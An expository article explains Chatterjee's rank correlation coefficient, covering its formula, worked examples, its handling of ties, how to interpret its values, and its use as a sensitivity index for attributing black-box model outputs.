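# Chatterjee's rank correlation coefficient and its use in explaining model outputs

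## Dependence, black-box models and sensitivity analysis

Chatterjee's rank correlation coefficient measures how nearly one variable, Y, is a function of another, X, whatever the shape of that function. *A New Coefficient of Correlation* (Chatterjee, 2021) introduced it as about as simple as the textbook correlation coefficients, but able to detect relations they miss. In large samples it coincides with an index from sensitivity analysis, the field that studies how a model's inputs influence its output. The same calculation can therefore score the columns of a data table, or the regions of an image, by how strongly each affects a model's output.

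### Dependence and rank

A random variable is a quantity whose value depends on chance, such as the height of a person picked at random from a crowd. Two random variables X and Y are independent when learning the value of X doesn't change the probabilities of Y's possible values. Otherwise they are dependent, to a greater or lesser degree. The strongest form is functional dependence, which *Regression dependence* (Siburg and Stoimenov, 2009) defines as the existence of a function g such that Y = g(X) with probability one, so that knowing X is enough to know Y. For cases in between, the paper uses the idea of predictability: the less Y varies when X has a given value, the more strongly Y depends on X.

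This definition puts almost no conditions on g, which may rise, fall, oscillate or jump. In a monotone relation, Y only rises or only falls as X rises. A monotone tendency and functional dependence can each occur without the other. Weight tends to rise with height, but people of the same height differ in weight, so weight is not a function of height. The length of the day is very nearly a function of the date, but it rises for half the year and falls for the other half.

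Several of the coefficients below use ranks instead of raw values. The rank of an observation is its position in the sample sorted from smallest to largest, so the values 3.1, 0.4 and 250 have ranks 2, 1 and 3. Ranks preserve the order of the values but not the distances between them, so replacing 250 with 4 would leave the ranks unchanged.

### The classical coefficients and the parabola

The three best-known measures of association all range from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation coefficient is the covariance of X and Y divided by the product of their standard deviations. It measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and it reaches 1 or −1 only if they lie exactly on a sloping line. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's coefficient applied to the ranks, so it equals 1 whenever the points lie on a rising curve, even if the curve is not a straight line. Kendall's τ takes the number of pairs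 of observations in which the point with the larger X also has the larger Y, subtracts the number in which it has the smaller Y, and divides the result by the total number of pairs.

Let X take the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 while Y takes the values 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients are both exactly 1 because Y rises whenever X does, but Pearson's is about 0.76 because the relationship is far from linear.

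Chatterjee grants that the three coefficients are very powerful for linear and monotone relations, and that statisticians have a well-developed theory for computing p-values from them. His objection is that they do badly on relations that are not monotone, even when the data contain no noise at all. The standard illustration is a symmetric parabola, Y = X², here with five points (tied values of Y share the average of their ranks):

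| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Y = X² | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Rank of X | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank of Y | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

X determines Y completely, but Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients are all zero. Because X has mean zero, the numerator of Pearson's coefficient is the sum of the products XY, which is −8 − 1 + 0 + 1 + 8 = 0. For Spearman's coefficient, the ranks of X differ from their mean by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and multiplying these differences by the ranks of Y and adding the products gives −9 − 2.5 + 0 + 2.5 + 9 = 0. Kendall's coefficient compares ten pairs of points. As X increases, Y rises in four pairs, falls in four and is tied in two, so the rises and falls cancel.

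Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients between X and Y = X² are zero for any distribution of X that is symmetric about zero, so the small sample does not explain the result. Replacing X with −X flips the sign of each coefficient but leaves the joint distribution of X and X² unchanged, so each coefficient equals its own negative and must be zero. In a random sample, the values scatter around zero and tend to get closer to it as the sample grows. The result depends on the range of X. If X is uniform from 0 to 1 instead of from −1 to 1, the same formula gives Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients of 1 and a Pearson coefficient of about 0.97.

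So a value near zero from any of the three does not establish independence, because the rising and falling stretches may cancel.

### Black-box models and attributions

The same cancellation can happen inside a model. A model here is a function f that turns a list of inputs X₁, …, X_d into an output Y = f(X₁, …, X_d). Examples include a physical simulation and a neural network that takes a photograph and returns a probability that it shows a dog. A black-box model is studied only through its inputs and outputs, either because its internals are inaccessible or because the method does not need them. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) contrasts this approach with white-box methods, which estimate the importance of each pixel from gradients (the rates at which the output changes with each input) or other internal quantities of the network. The RISE method only requires running the network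 on altered copies of the image.

An attribution is a score for each input feature or image region, meant to show its importance to the model's output. For a model of loan applications, the features might be income, age and existing debt, and the attribution is a short list of numbers. For an image, it is usually a map that can be laid over the picture, with a score for every pixel or grid cell.

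To obtain such scores from a black box, an analyst has to change the input and observe the output. These changes are called perturbations, and the analyst draws them at random from a perturbation distribution. Image perturbations usually use a mask, a set of values that set how strongly to alter each region. A value of 1 might leave a region unchanged, 0 might paint it black, and values in between might darken it partly. Other rules blur the region or fill it with a neutral colour. The scores describe the model's response to the alterations the analyst chose.

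### Local and global sensitivity analysis

Engineers faced the same problem with simulation codes long before people tried to explain image classifiers. Their older approach, local sensitivity analysis, makes small changes around one chosen input, which amounts to estimating the partial derivatives of f at that point. According to *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014), researchers developed global sensitivity analysis from the late 1980s to overcome the limits of the local approach. It treats the inputs as random variables and studies how variation in each, over its whole range, contributes to variation in the output.

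Local and global sensitivity analyses of the parabola Y = X² can give completely different results. The derivative is zero at X = 0, so a local analysis there finds no sensitivity to X, while the slope is 2 at X = 1 and −2 at X = −1. A global analysis over the range from −1 to 1 should attribute all the variation in Y to X, but whether it does depends on the measure. Practitioners have used Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients, among others. Iooss and Lemaître say that the analyst must first check that the model is close to linear before using Pearson's, and close to monotone before using Spearman's.

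Iooss and Lemaître's running example shows what can go wrong when a model fails that check. The model is a simplified simulation of a river beside an industrial site. Its eight random inputs include the yearly maximum flow and the height of a protective dyke, which varies uniformly between 7 and 9 metres, and one of its outputs is the cost associated with the dyke. Iooss and Lemaître first applied a screening method that moves one input at a time by a fixed step, from several random starting points, and averages the absolute changes in the output. In 45 runs of the model, it placed dyke height among the inputs with a strong influence on cost. They then fitted a linear regression to 100 runs and squared the standardised coefficients. For independent inputs, each squared coefficient is in effect the square of Pearson's correlation between that input and the output. The value for dyke height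 was 0.00, and the version based on ranks gave 0.06.

The cost formula suggests why. A higher dyke reduces the terms for flooding and maintenance, but above 8 metres it also costs more to build. These opposing effects can partly cancel in a correlation, which adds up signed changes, but not in the screening method, which averages absolute ones. The exact figures deserve little weight, since Iooss and Lemaître warn that another sample of 100 runs could give noticeably different ones. Still, the regression explained only about 70% of the variance in cost, with or without ranks, which was a sign that the relation was neither linear nor monotone.

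Machine learning also uses "local" and "global" in a second sense. A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as why a network called a photograph a dog, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, such as which features matter to its loan decisions in general. An importance map for a single photograph is therefore a local explanation, but the sensitivity analysis behind it may be global, because the masks can range from leaving a region alone to removing it. To avoid confusion, it is safest to reserve "local" and "global" for kinds of sensitivity analysis and to refer otherwise to explaining one prediction or explaining a model over a dataset.

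### How the two subjects meet

Suppose an analyst divides a photograph into 16 regions, draws 500 random masks, runs the classifier on the 500 altered photographs and records each output. The result is a table with 500 rows, 16 columns of mask values and one column of outputs. Explaining the prediction is now a statistical problem of measuring how strongly the output depends on each of the 16 mask columns. Any measure of dependence can score the columns, and researchers have tried several. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) uses Sobol' indices, which are shares of the output's variance. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which compares observations through a similarity function called a kernel. Chatterjee's coefficient can also score the columns. To explain a model over a dataset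 instead, the analyst fills the rows with different cases, such as 500 loan applicants, and scores the feature columns in the same way.

### Where the coefficient came from

Statisticians had proposed many remedies for the weakness of the classical coefficients before 2021, but Chatterjee had two complaints about them. First, most are designed to test whether two variables are independent and give little indication of how strong the relation is. A few reach their maximum when one variable is a function of the other, but they can also reach it when the relation is very noisy, as he proves for two popular measures, the maximal correlation coefficient and the maximal information coefficient. Second, most have no simple theory for their distribution under independence, so computing a p-value requires reshuffling the data many times, which is slow.

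Chatterjee's coefficient, ξₙ, is calculated by sorting the data by X and applying a short formula to the ranks of Y. As the sample grows, it converges to a quantity ξ between 0 and 1. Independent variables always have a ξ of 0 and dependent ones never do, while ξ reaches 1 exactly when Y is a function of X. For the parabola, ξ(X, Y) is 1, but ξ(Y, X) is less than 1 because each positive value of Y corresponds to two possible values of X. Chatterjee kept this asymmetry deliberately, because a user may want to know specifically whether Y is a function of X.

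The limit ξ was older than the coefficient, as Chatterjee acknowledges. Siburg and Stoimenov had reached it in 2009 from the idea of predictability. They first replace X and Y, which they assume to be continuous, by their positions U and V within their own distributions, so that both run evenly from 0 to 1. Writing F(v | u) for the probability that V is at most v when U equals u, they define

r(X, Y) = 6 ∫∫ F(v | u)² dv du − 2,

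where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The constants fix the two ends of the scale. Under independence F(v | u) is simply v, the double integral of v² is 1/3, and r is 0. If Y is a function of X, then u settles where V lies and F(v | u) is always either 0 or 1. Squaring changes neither number, the integral becomes that of F itself, which is always 1/2, and r is 1. For continuous variables r and ξ are the same quantity. Siburg and Stoimenov thought that no earlier measure had met both conditions. The mathematician Alfréd Rényi, they recall, had considered demanding the value 1 for functional dependence alone, and had left the demand out as too restrictive.

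Dette, Siburg and Stoimenov published the journal version of this line of work in 2013, as *A Copula-Based Non-parametric Measure of Regression Dependence*. Some statisticians therefore credit them with the quantity. *On the power of Chatterjee rank correlation* (2020) describes it as first proposed by Dette and his co-authors, and *The exact Spearman rho-footrule region via optimal transport* (2026) still calls it the Dette-Siburg-Stoimenov measure. Chatterjee added a much easier way to estimate it from data and a definition that also covers variables that are not continuous. The 2013 estimator requires the user to choose tuning parameters and assumes that the joint distribution is smooth. According to Chatterjee, its running time grows like n^(5/3), compared with n log n for his own. For a million observations, ignoring constant factors, that means ten billion steps for the 2013 estimator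 and about twenty million for Chatterjee's.

Chatterjee submitted his paper in October 2019. In March 2020, Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues posted the first version of *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026). They pointed out that ξ equals the Cramér–von Mises index, an existing sensitivity index for models, and that a single sample of model runs is enough to estimate it for every input.

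## How the coefficient is computed and why it detects non-monotone dependence

Chatterjee's coefficient uses only the order of the X values and the ranks of the Y values. Suppose there are n pairs of observations, with no ties in either variable. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Sort the pairs by X, from the smallest X to the largest.
2. Replace each Y with its rank among all the Y values. In the sorted order, these ranks are r₁, r₂, …, rₙ.
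3. Take the absolute difference between each rank and the next one, and add up the n − 1 differences.
4. Insert the sum into the formula

ξₙ(X, Y) = 1 − 3 Σ |rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ| / (n² − 1).

### A parabola worked by hand

Let x take the values −3, −2, …, 3 and let y = (x − 0.1)². The shift of 0.1 avoids ties in y by making the left arm of the parabola slightly higher than the right.

| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
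| x | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| y | 9.61 | 4.41 | 1.21 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 3.61 | 8.41 |
| Rank of y | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Difference from the next rank | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | |

The differences add up to 11, and n² − 1 is 48, so ξₙ = 1 − 33/48 = 0.3125. For the same points, Pearson's coefficient is −0.11 and Spearman's is −0.21. Both would be exactly zero without the shift.

The value of 0.3125 is low for a curve with no noise because it comes from only seven points. With 101 evenly spaced points on the same curve, and a shift of less than half the gap between neighbouring points, the ranks keep their pattern: 101, 99, …, 3, 1, 2, 4, …, 100. The 99 differences of 2 and one difference of 1 add up to 199, so the coefficient is 1 − 597/10,200, or about 0.94. Spearman's coefficient moves closer to zero, to about −0.015.

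### Why comparing neighbours works

The constants in the formula come from the case where the order of the points carries no information about Y. Two different ranks drawn at random from 1 to n differ by (n + 1)/3 on average, so n − 1 such differences sum to (n² − 1)/3 on average. The coefficient is therefore 1 minus the ratio of the observed sum to the average sum over all possible orderings. With seven points the average is 16, and the parabola's sum is 11, so the coefficient is 1 − 11/16.

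If Y depends on X, observations with similar X tend to have similar Y, so when the observations are sorted by X, the Y ranks of neighbours are closer together than in a random order. The coefficient uses the absolute differences between these ranks, so it does not matter whether the curve is rising or falling. In the parabola example, the ranks fall from 7 to 1 on the left arm and rise from 1 to 6 on the right, but the differences between neighbours are small on both arms.

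The argument also covers noisy data, and *A survey of some recent developments in measures of association* (Chatterjee, 2023) sketches it for continuous variables. In a large sample, two neighbours have almost the same X, so their Y values behave like two independent draws from the distribution of Y at that X. The differences between their Y ranks measure how much Y varies when X is fixed. If Y is a function of X, the two draws coincide, the sum of these differences becomes negligible next to (n² − 1)/3, and ξₙ approaches 1. If X and Y are independent, the two draws differ as much as any two Y values would, and ξₙ approaches 0. Between these cases, the limit ξ depends on how much of Y's variation remains at each X.

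The function doesn't have to be continuous. At a jump, one pair of neighbours may have very different ranks, but a single difference can't exceed n − 1, so each jump lowers the coefficient by at most 3/(n + 1). With 1,000 observations, ten jumps lower it by at most 0.03. Chatterjee proved that the coefficient converges for any distribution of X and Y in which Y is not constant. He describes the claim about neighbours as the tricky part of the proof, since the function may be far more irregular than a curve with a few jumps.

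The documentation for *chatterjeexi*, a function in the Python library SciPy, shows how noise lowers the coefficient. For 100 random values of x between 0 and 10 and y = sin(x), the coefficient is 0.90. Adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowers it to 0.80, and standard deviations of 0.5 and 1 lower it to 0.42 and 0.17.

### Transformations and computing time

ξₙ depends only on the order of the values, so any strictly increasing transformation of X or Y leaves it unchanged. Taking the square root of y in the seven-point example turns the parabola into a V, but the ranks and the coefficient stay the same. Likewise, measuring income in dollars or on a logarithmic scale gives the same coefficient, and an extremely large Y value affects it no more than any other value that ranks highest.

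Reversing the order of either variable also leaves ξₙ unchanged when there are no ties, because the absolute differences between neighbouring ranks stay the same. ξₙ therefore doesn't indicate the direction of a relation. A rising line and a falling line get the same positive value, and telling them apart requires a plot or a classical coefficient.

Sorting accounts for the n log n running time, since the subtractions and the sum take only about n steps. In the R package by Chatterjee and Holmes (2023), the core calculation takes fewer than ten lines. In Chatterjee's timings on 10,000 observations, a test of independence based on ξₙ took 0.011 seconds, while a test based on distance correlation, which compares all pairs of observations, took 89 seconds. Part of the gap arose because the distance correlation test also repeated its calculation on 200 reshuffled copies of the data.

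### Exchanging X and Y

The formula treats the two variables differently, sorting by X and ranking Y. To find out whether X is a function of Y, an analyst has to sort by Y and rank X, which gives ξₙ(Y, X). To detect a functional relation in either direction, Chatterjee suggests taking the larger of the two values.

In the seven-point example, sorting by y puts the x values in the order 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3. Their ranks are 4, 5, 3, 6, 2, 7, 1, and the absolute differences between consecutive ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. They sum to 21, more than the average of 16 for a random order, so ξₙ(Y, X) = 1 − 21/16 = −0.3125.

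A negative value may look like a contradiction, since the limit ξ lies between 0 and 1. But the limit applies to random samples, and these seven points are a regular grid. Suppose instead that X is random and uniform on [−1, 1] and Y = X². The positive and the negative X that share a value of Y are equally likely, so when the observations are sorted by Y, the sign of X behaves like a series of coin flips:

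- About half of all neighbouring pairs have X values of the same sign. These values are almost equal, so their ranks hardly differ.
- The other half have opposite signs. The ranks of X and −X are about n|X| apart, and |X| is 1/2 on average, so these pairs differ by n/2 on average.

Neighbouring ranks differ by about n/4 on average, compared with n/3 in a random order. The ratio is 3/4, so ξₙ(Y, X) converges to 0.25. On the shifted grid, apart from the point at zero, the signs always alternate, so neighbours lie on opposite arms. Adding points does not correct this, and the reverse coefficient is still about −0.49 with 101 grid points.

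That is almost the minimum of ξₙ, which Chatterjee puts at about −1/2 for large n. The minimum occurs when values from the top half of Y alternate with values from the bottom half. When X and Y are independent, ξₙ is often slightly negative by chance. Chatterjee writes that a large negative value can only mean that the data do not resemble a sample of independent draws from one distribution.

### The ceiling in small samples and rapid oscillation

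Even a perfect relation can't bring ξₙ to 1 in a finite sample. The ranks run from 1 to n, so the differences can't add up to less than n − 1, and the highest possible value is

1 − 3(n − 1)/(n² − 1) = (n − 2)/(n + 1).

The coefficient's maximum is 0.625 for seven observations, about 0.86 for 20, 0.97 for 100 and 0.994 for 500. Dalitz, Arning and Goebbels (2023) proved in *A Simple Bias Reduction for Chatterjee's Correlation* that only monotone data reach this maximum. If the ranks change direction, they cover part of the distance twice, which lowers the coefficient. The seven-point parabola's 0.3125 is half the 0.625 that seven points on a straight line would give.

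The same reasoning gives a lower limit for any noiseless curve. Suppose the curve has p stretches on which it only rises or only falls. The ranks can change by at most n − 1 in total along each stretch, so the sum is at most p(n − 1), and ξₙ is at least 1 − 3p/(n + 1). A parabola has two such stretches, so ξₙ is at least 0.94 for 101 points. Chatterjee's simulations include the curve cos(8πX) for X between −1 and 1, which has 16 stretches. With 100 observations and no noise, its ξₙ is at least 0.52. Guaranteeing a value of at least 0.9 requires 59 observations for the parabola and 479 for the cosine.

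Once the number of stretches approaches a third of the number of observations, the guarantee is no longer useful. If the curve goes up and down several times between neighbouring observations, their Y values are nearly unrelated. In a random sample, ξₙ is then close to zero, as it would be for independent variables, even though Y is exactly a function of X. On an evenly spaced grid, ξₙ can fall even lower, towards −1/2, because the points may alternate between peaks and troughs. For any given curve, ξₙ approaches 1 as the random sample grows. But no single sample size is large enough for every curve, and a value near zero in a small sample doesn't rule out a very rapid oscillation.

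This is consistent with the coefficient's good record with oscillating signals. In simulations with 100 observations, Chatterjee found that a test based on ξₙ detected the cosine and a W-shaped curve better than four competing tests. Those curves oscillated slowly enough for several observations to fall on each rising or falling stretch. A value of 0.5, though far from 1, is much higher than 100 observations of independent variables would plausibly give.

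Some statisticians have changed the formula so that it gets closer to 1 with fewer observations. *A family of Chatterjee's correlation coefficients and their properties* (2024) compares the original with versions that square or cube the rank differences. With 100 observations on noiseless winding curves, both versions came closer to 1 than the original. This is probably because squaring or cubing makes small rank differences even smaller relative to large ones. In the 101-point parabola, most rank differences are 2, compared with a typical difference of 34 in a random order. Scaled so that a random order averages zero, the squared version gives 0.998 for this parabola instead of 0.94.

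Squaring can miss dependence entirely, though, as it does when X and Y = X² are exchanged. For a random sample, the squared version of the reverse coefficient converges to 0, while the original converges to 0.25. The squared version detects only changes in the average rank of X, which is the same at every value of Y.

### Ties

Real data often contain equal values. For tied Y values, the general formula needs two counts for each observation in the sorted order: rᵢ is the number of Y values less than or equal to this one, and lᵢ is the number greater than or equal to it. The coefficient is

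ξₙ(X, Y) = 1 − n Σ |rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ| / (2 Σ lᵢ(n − lᵢ)).

Tied values all receive the highest rank in their group, not the average rank that Spearman's coefficient uses. Without ties, the formula reduces to the simpler one. In both cases, the coefficient is 1 minus the ratio of the observed sum to its average over all orderings. If all Y values are equal, the denominator is zero and the coefficient is undefined.

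For the unshifted parabola with x = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and y = 4, 1, 0, 1, 4, the counts are:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| r | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| l | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The rank differences add up to 8, and the sum of l(5 − l) is 20, so ξₙ is 1 − (5 × 8)/(2 × 20) = 0, the same value that the three classical coefficients give. Unlike them, ξₙ rises as the symmetric parabola gets more points, to 0.25 with seven and 0.94 with 101. Ties can also change the maximum value of ξₙ, for which Dalitz and colleagues give a general bound. For these five Y values the maximum is 0.5, the same as for five untied values. For four values, the maximum is 0.4 without ties, 0.5 for the values 0, 0, 1, 1, and 0.33 for the values 0, 1, 1, 1.

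Ties in X cause a different problem, because they leave the sorted order undetermined. Chatterjee orders tied observations at random, so two runs on the same data can give different coefficients. He notes that this hardly matters in large samples, and that averaging over the possible orders is an alternative.

Software doesn't always break ties at random. The R function by Chatterjee and Holmes does, but SciPy leaves the order of tied X values to the implementation and recommends adding a tiny amount of random noise to X first. Skipping this step can make the coefficient badly wrong. Suppose X is a switch with the values 0 and 1, it has no effect on Y, and the rows of the data file are sorted by Y. If a program keeps tied rows in file order, Y rises steadily through the zeros and again through the ones, and the coefficient comes out close to 1. SciPy's documentation demonstrates random tie-breaking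 on 1,000 pairs of unrelated integers from 0 to 9. One random ordering of the ties gave −0.030, and the average over 9,999 orderings was 0.001.

### Galton's peas

Chatterjee illustrated both ties and asymmetry with Francis Galton's sweet pea data. In 1875, Galton gave packets of seeds to seven friends, who grew the plants and returned the new seeds (Stanton, 2001, *Galton, Pearson, and the Peas*). The original seeds were uniform within each packet but varied between packets. The version of the data available for the statistical language R has 700 rows, each with the diameters of a mother pea and a daughter pea.

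Let X be the mother's diameter and Y the daughter's. Their Pearson correlation is about 0.35. X takes only seven different values, so Chatterjee averaged ξₙ(X, Y) over ten thousand random orderings of the ties and got about 0.11. In the other direction, ξₙ(Y, X) was about 0.92, which would mean that the daughter's diameter almost determines the mother's.

In the R file, mothers of size 15 have daughters of many sizes, including 46 of size 13.77, 14 of size 14.77 and 9 of size 15.77. But each daughter size occurs with only one mother size, so every daughter of size 13.77 has a mother of size 15. Sorting the rows by daughter size therefore gives 52 blocks, each with a single mother size. The rank of X changes only between blocks, so the sum stays small.

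Chatterjee suspected a quirk in how the data had been collected or recorded, and he doubted that rounding alone could explain it. The cause appears to be that the 700 rows were generated from a printed table, according to the file's documentation page, psychTools' *Galton's Peas*. The table, from Galton's *Natural Inheritance*, gives the percentage of daughter peas in each of eight size classes, from under 15 to above 21 hundredths of an inch, for each of seven mother sizes. The classes are the same for every mother size.

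The R file contains the same numbers, but with different decimals for each mother size. Daughters' diameters all end in .77 for size-15 mothers, .28 for size-16 mothers, and .92 for size-17 mothers. These decimals make each group's mean match the one Galton printed. For size-15 mothers, for example, the rows average 15.30, and Galton's figure is 15.3. The decimals of a daughter's diameter also identify the mother's size.

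With the daughters back in Galton's eight shared classes, ξₙ averaged over the orderings of the ties is only about 0.03 in either direction. The coefficient of 0.92 correctly described the file, in which X is a function of Y, but that function came from how someone had rebuilt the data, not from the peas.

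## What a value between 0 and 1 means

Galton's mother and daughter peas have a Pearson correlation of about 0.35 and a ξₙ of about 0.11. Both numbers are correct, but they are on different scales. Knowing what ξ, the limit of ξₙ, averages helps to interpret a value between 0 and 1.

### One threshold at a time

For a number t, let 1{Y ≥ t} equal 1 if Y is at least t and 0 otherwise. If it equals 1 with probability p, its variance is p(1 − p). Knowing X changes this probability from p to P(Y ≥ t | X), which may be higher for some values of X and lower for others. The more this probability varies with X, the more X helps predict whether Y is at least t, for this t.

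Chatterjee's limit compares the two variances after averaging each over all thresholds:

ξ(X, Y) = ∫ Var(P(Y ≥ t | X)) dμ(t) / ∫ Var(1{Y ≥ t}) dμ(t).

Here μ is the probability distribution of Y. Integrating over μ averages over thresholds drawn at random from that distribution.

Suppose a lamp's switch is on with probability 0.4 and, independently, its bulb works with probability 0.5. Let X be 1 if the switch is on and Y be 1 if the lamp is lit. The only threshold that matters is t = 1. The lamp is lit with probability 0.2, so the variance in the denominator is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Given X, the probability that the lamp is lit is 0.5 if the switch is on and 0 if it is off, so the variance in the numerator is 0.5² × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.06. Therefore ξ is 0.06/0.16 = 0.375. Chatterjee simulated a pair of variables with these probabilities, and ξₙ averaged 0.374 over ten thousand samples of 1,000 observations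 each.

### Why the two ends are exact

For each threshold, the variance of the yes-or-no answer splits into two parts:

Var(1{Y ≥ t}) = Var(P(Y ≥ t | X)) + E[P(Y ≥ t | X)(1 − P(Y ≥ t | X))].

X accounts for the first part, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. Neither part can be negative, so ξ lies between 0 and 1.

If X and Y are independent, P(Y ≥ t | X) equals p whatever X is, so the first part is zero at every threshold and ξ is 0. Conversely, if ξ is 0, the variances average to zero, and because variances are never negative, nearly all of them must be zero. So P(Y ≥ t | X) doesn't depend on X, except perhaps at thresholds where Y has no probability of landing. Chatterjee's proof covers these thresholds as well. Each one either has thresholds arbitrarily close to it where the result already holds, or lies in a range where Y never falls, and moving t across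 that range doesn't change the probabilities. The distribution of Y is therefore the same at every X, so X and Y are independent.

If ξ is 1, the remaining uncertainty is zero, so P(Y ≥ t | X) must be either 0 or 1 at each threshold t that matters. For a given X, this probability starts at 1 for very low thresholds and can only fall as t rises, so it drops from 1 to 0 in a single step. This step occurs at the value of Y and its location depends only on X, so Y = f(X). Conversely, if Y is a function of X, each of these probabilities is 0 or 1, so the remaining uncertainty is zero and ξ = 1.

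### Two outputs drawn at the same X

For continuous Y there is an equivalent picture that gives the values in between a concrete meaning. Draw an X, then draw two outputs Y and Y′ independently from the distribution of Y at that X, like the weights of two strangers of the same height. Let V and V′ be their positions within the overall distribution of Y, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Then

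ξ(X, Y) = 1 − 3 E|V − V′|.

The formula follows from the threshold version. The gap |V − V′| is the probability that a randomly chosen threshold falls between the two outputs. For a given X and t, the probability that exactly one of the two outputs reaches t is 2q(1 − q), where q = P(Y ≥ t | X). The average gap is therefore twice the remaining uncertainty, which is q(1 − q) averaged over X and t. The denominator of ξ is the average of p(1 − p), where p = P(Y ≥ t) is uniform between 0 and 1, and this average is 1/6. Dividing half the average gap by 1/6 gives three times the average gap, so ξ = 1 − 3 × (average gap).

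If knowing X doesn't help, V and V′ are unrelated positions and lie 1/3 apart on average, or 33.3 percentile points. So ξ is the proportion by which knowing X shrinks this average gap. The gap is 25 points at ξ = 0.25 and 3.3 points at ξ = 0.9.

Chatterjee's proof that ξₙ converges to ξ treats neighbours in the sorted data as two such draws, which requires P(Y ≥ t | X) to be nearly the same at both neighbours' X values. When this probability is an irregular function of X, he uses Lusin's theorem, which states that any measurable function agrees with a continuous one outside a set of arbitrarily small probability. He also shows that neighbours rarely fall in that set, because they do so at most twice as often as a random X. It follows that the average of ξₙ converges to ξ. Values from individual samples stay close to that average because replacing one observation changes the coefficient by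 at most a constant divided by n.

As a benchmark, suppose that knowing X narrows Y to one of k equally likely slices of its range but gives no information about where in the slice it falls. Two outputs at the same X then lie 1/(3k) apart on average, with ranks scaled from 0 to 1, so ξ = 1 − 1/k. Knowing only whether Y is in its upper or lower half gives ξ = 0.5, and knowing only its decile gives ξ = 0.9.

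Chatterjee gives an example very close to the first case, with 200 points drawn from two round clouds centred at (0, 0) and (5, 5). X shows which cloud a point is in, but within a cloud it has no bearing on Y. The maximal information coefficient was 1.00 and the maximal correlation was 0.99, as if there were no noise, while ξₙ was 0.48.

### Jointly normal variables

The normal distribution gives the most familiar yardstick. If X and Y are jointly normal with Pearson correlation ρ, two outputs drawn at the same X have correlation ρ² with each other, since all they share is the part of Y that X accounts for. As Limbach (2026), in *Dependence functions based on Chatterjee's rank correlation*, explains, a classical arcsine formula then gives

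ξ = (3/π) arcsin((1 + ρ²)/2) − 1/2.

| Pearson correlation ρ | ρ² | ξ | Average gap between two outputs at the same X, in percentile points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 31.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 23.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 14.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 10.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 4.5 |

Reading ξ on Pearson's scale badly underrates the relation. A ξ of 0.14 looks negligible, yet for normal data it corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, which many fields would call substantial. A ξ of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.86. Squaring the correlation doesn't make the scales match either, because ξ is below ρ² throughout the table. The last column suggests that ξ is less likely than the correlation to overstate how well X predicts the output. With a correlation of 0.5, two outputs at the same X are still almost as far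 apart as two outputs picked at random.

The conversion to an equivalent correlation holds only when the variables are jointly normal or become so after each is rescaled. Relations shaped like a parabola or a wave have no equivalent correlation.

### How far ξ and Spearman's coefficient can differ

*The exact region and an inequality between Chatterjee's and Spearman's rank correlations* (Ansari and Rockel, 2026) determines every pair of values that the two coefficients can take together when X and Y are continuous. When ξ is 1, Spearman's coefficient can be anything from −1 to 1, as the parabola suggests. As ξ falls, this range narrows to between −0.425 and 0.425 at ξ = 0.1, and to only 0 at ξ = 0.

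The restriction is more informative as a lower limit on ξ for a given Spearman coefficient. If Spearman's coefficient is 0.7, ξ must be at least 0.3, but if it is 0, ξ can also be 0. Spearman's coefficient can exceed ξ by at most 0.4, which happens when the two are 0.7 and 0.3. Ordinary relations come close to this limit. For normal variables with a Pearson correlation of about 0.71, Spearman's coefficient is 0.69 and ξ is 0.31. The limit applies to population values, and the gap in a sample can be larger. Ansari and Rockel cite a specially constructed arrangement of 100 points with a Spearman coefficient of about 0.753 and a ξₙ of about 0.058.

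They also proved that ξ is never larger than the absolute value of Spearman's coefficient when Y is stochastically increasing or decreasing in X. The two are equal only under independence or a perfect monotone relation. Y is stochastically increasing in X if, for every threshold, the probability that Y reaches it never falls as X rises. Weight, for example, is roughly stochastically increasing in height.

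If ξ is larger than the absolute Spearman coefficient, Y is not stochastically increasing or decreasing in X, so the relationship can't be a straight line with independent noise added. In a sample, a small excess may be due to chance. ξ can also be larger when Y tends to increase with X in a weaker sense. Ansari and Rockel give an example in which X is uniform from 0 to 1 and Y equals X, except that the second and third quarters of the range are swapped. High values of X still generally go with high values of Y, and Spearman's coefficient is 0.81, but ξ is 1.

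For continuous variables, both coefficients can be written as integrals involving the conditional probabilities of Y given X. ξ is lower for monotone relations because its formula squares these probabilities, while Spearman's does not. Ansari and Rockel therefore suggest comparing √ξ, rather than ξ, with Spearman's coefficient. At the extreme pair, √ξ is about 0.55 and Spearman's coefficient is 0.7. The square root is not an exact conversion, and in one of their examples it is higher than Spearman's coefficient, at 0.63 against 0.6. In practice, nearly everyone reports ξ itself.

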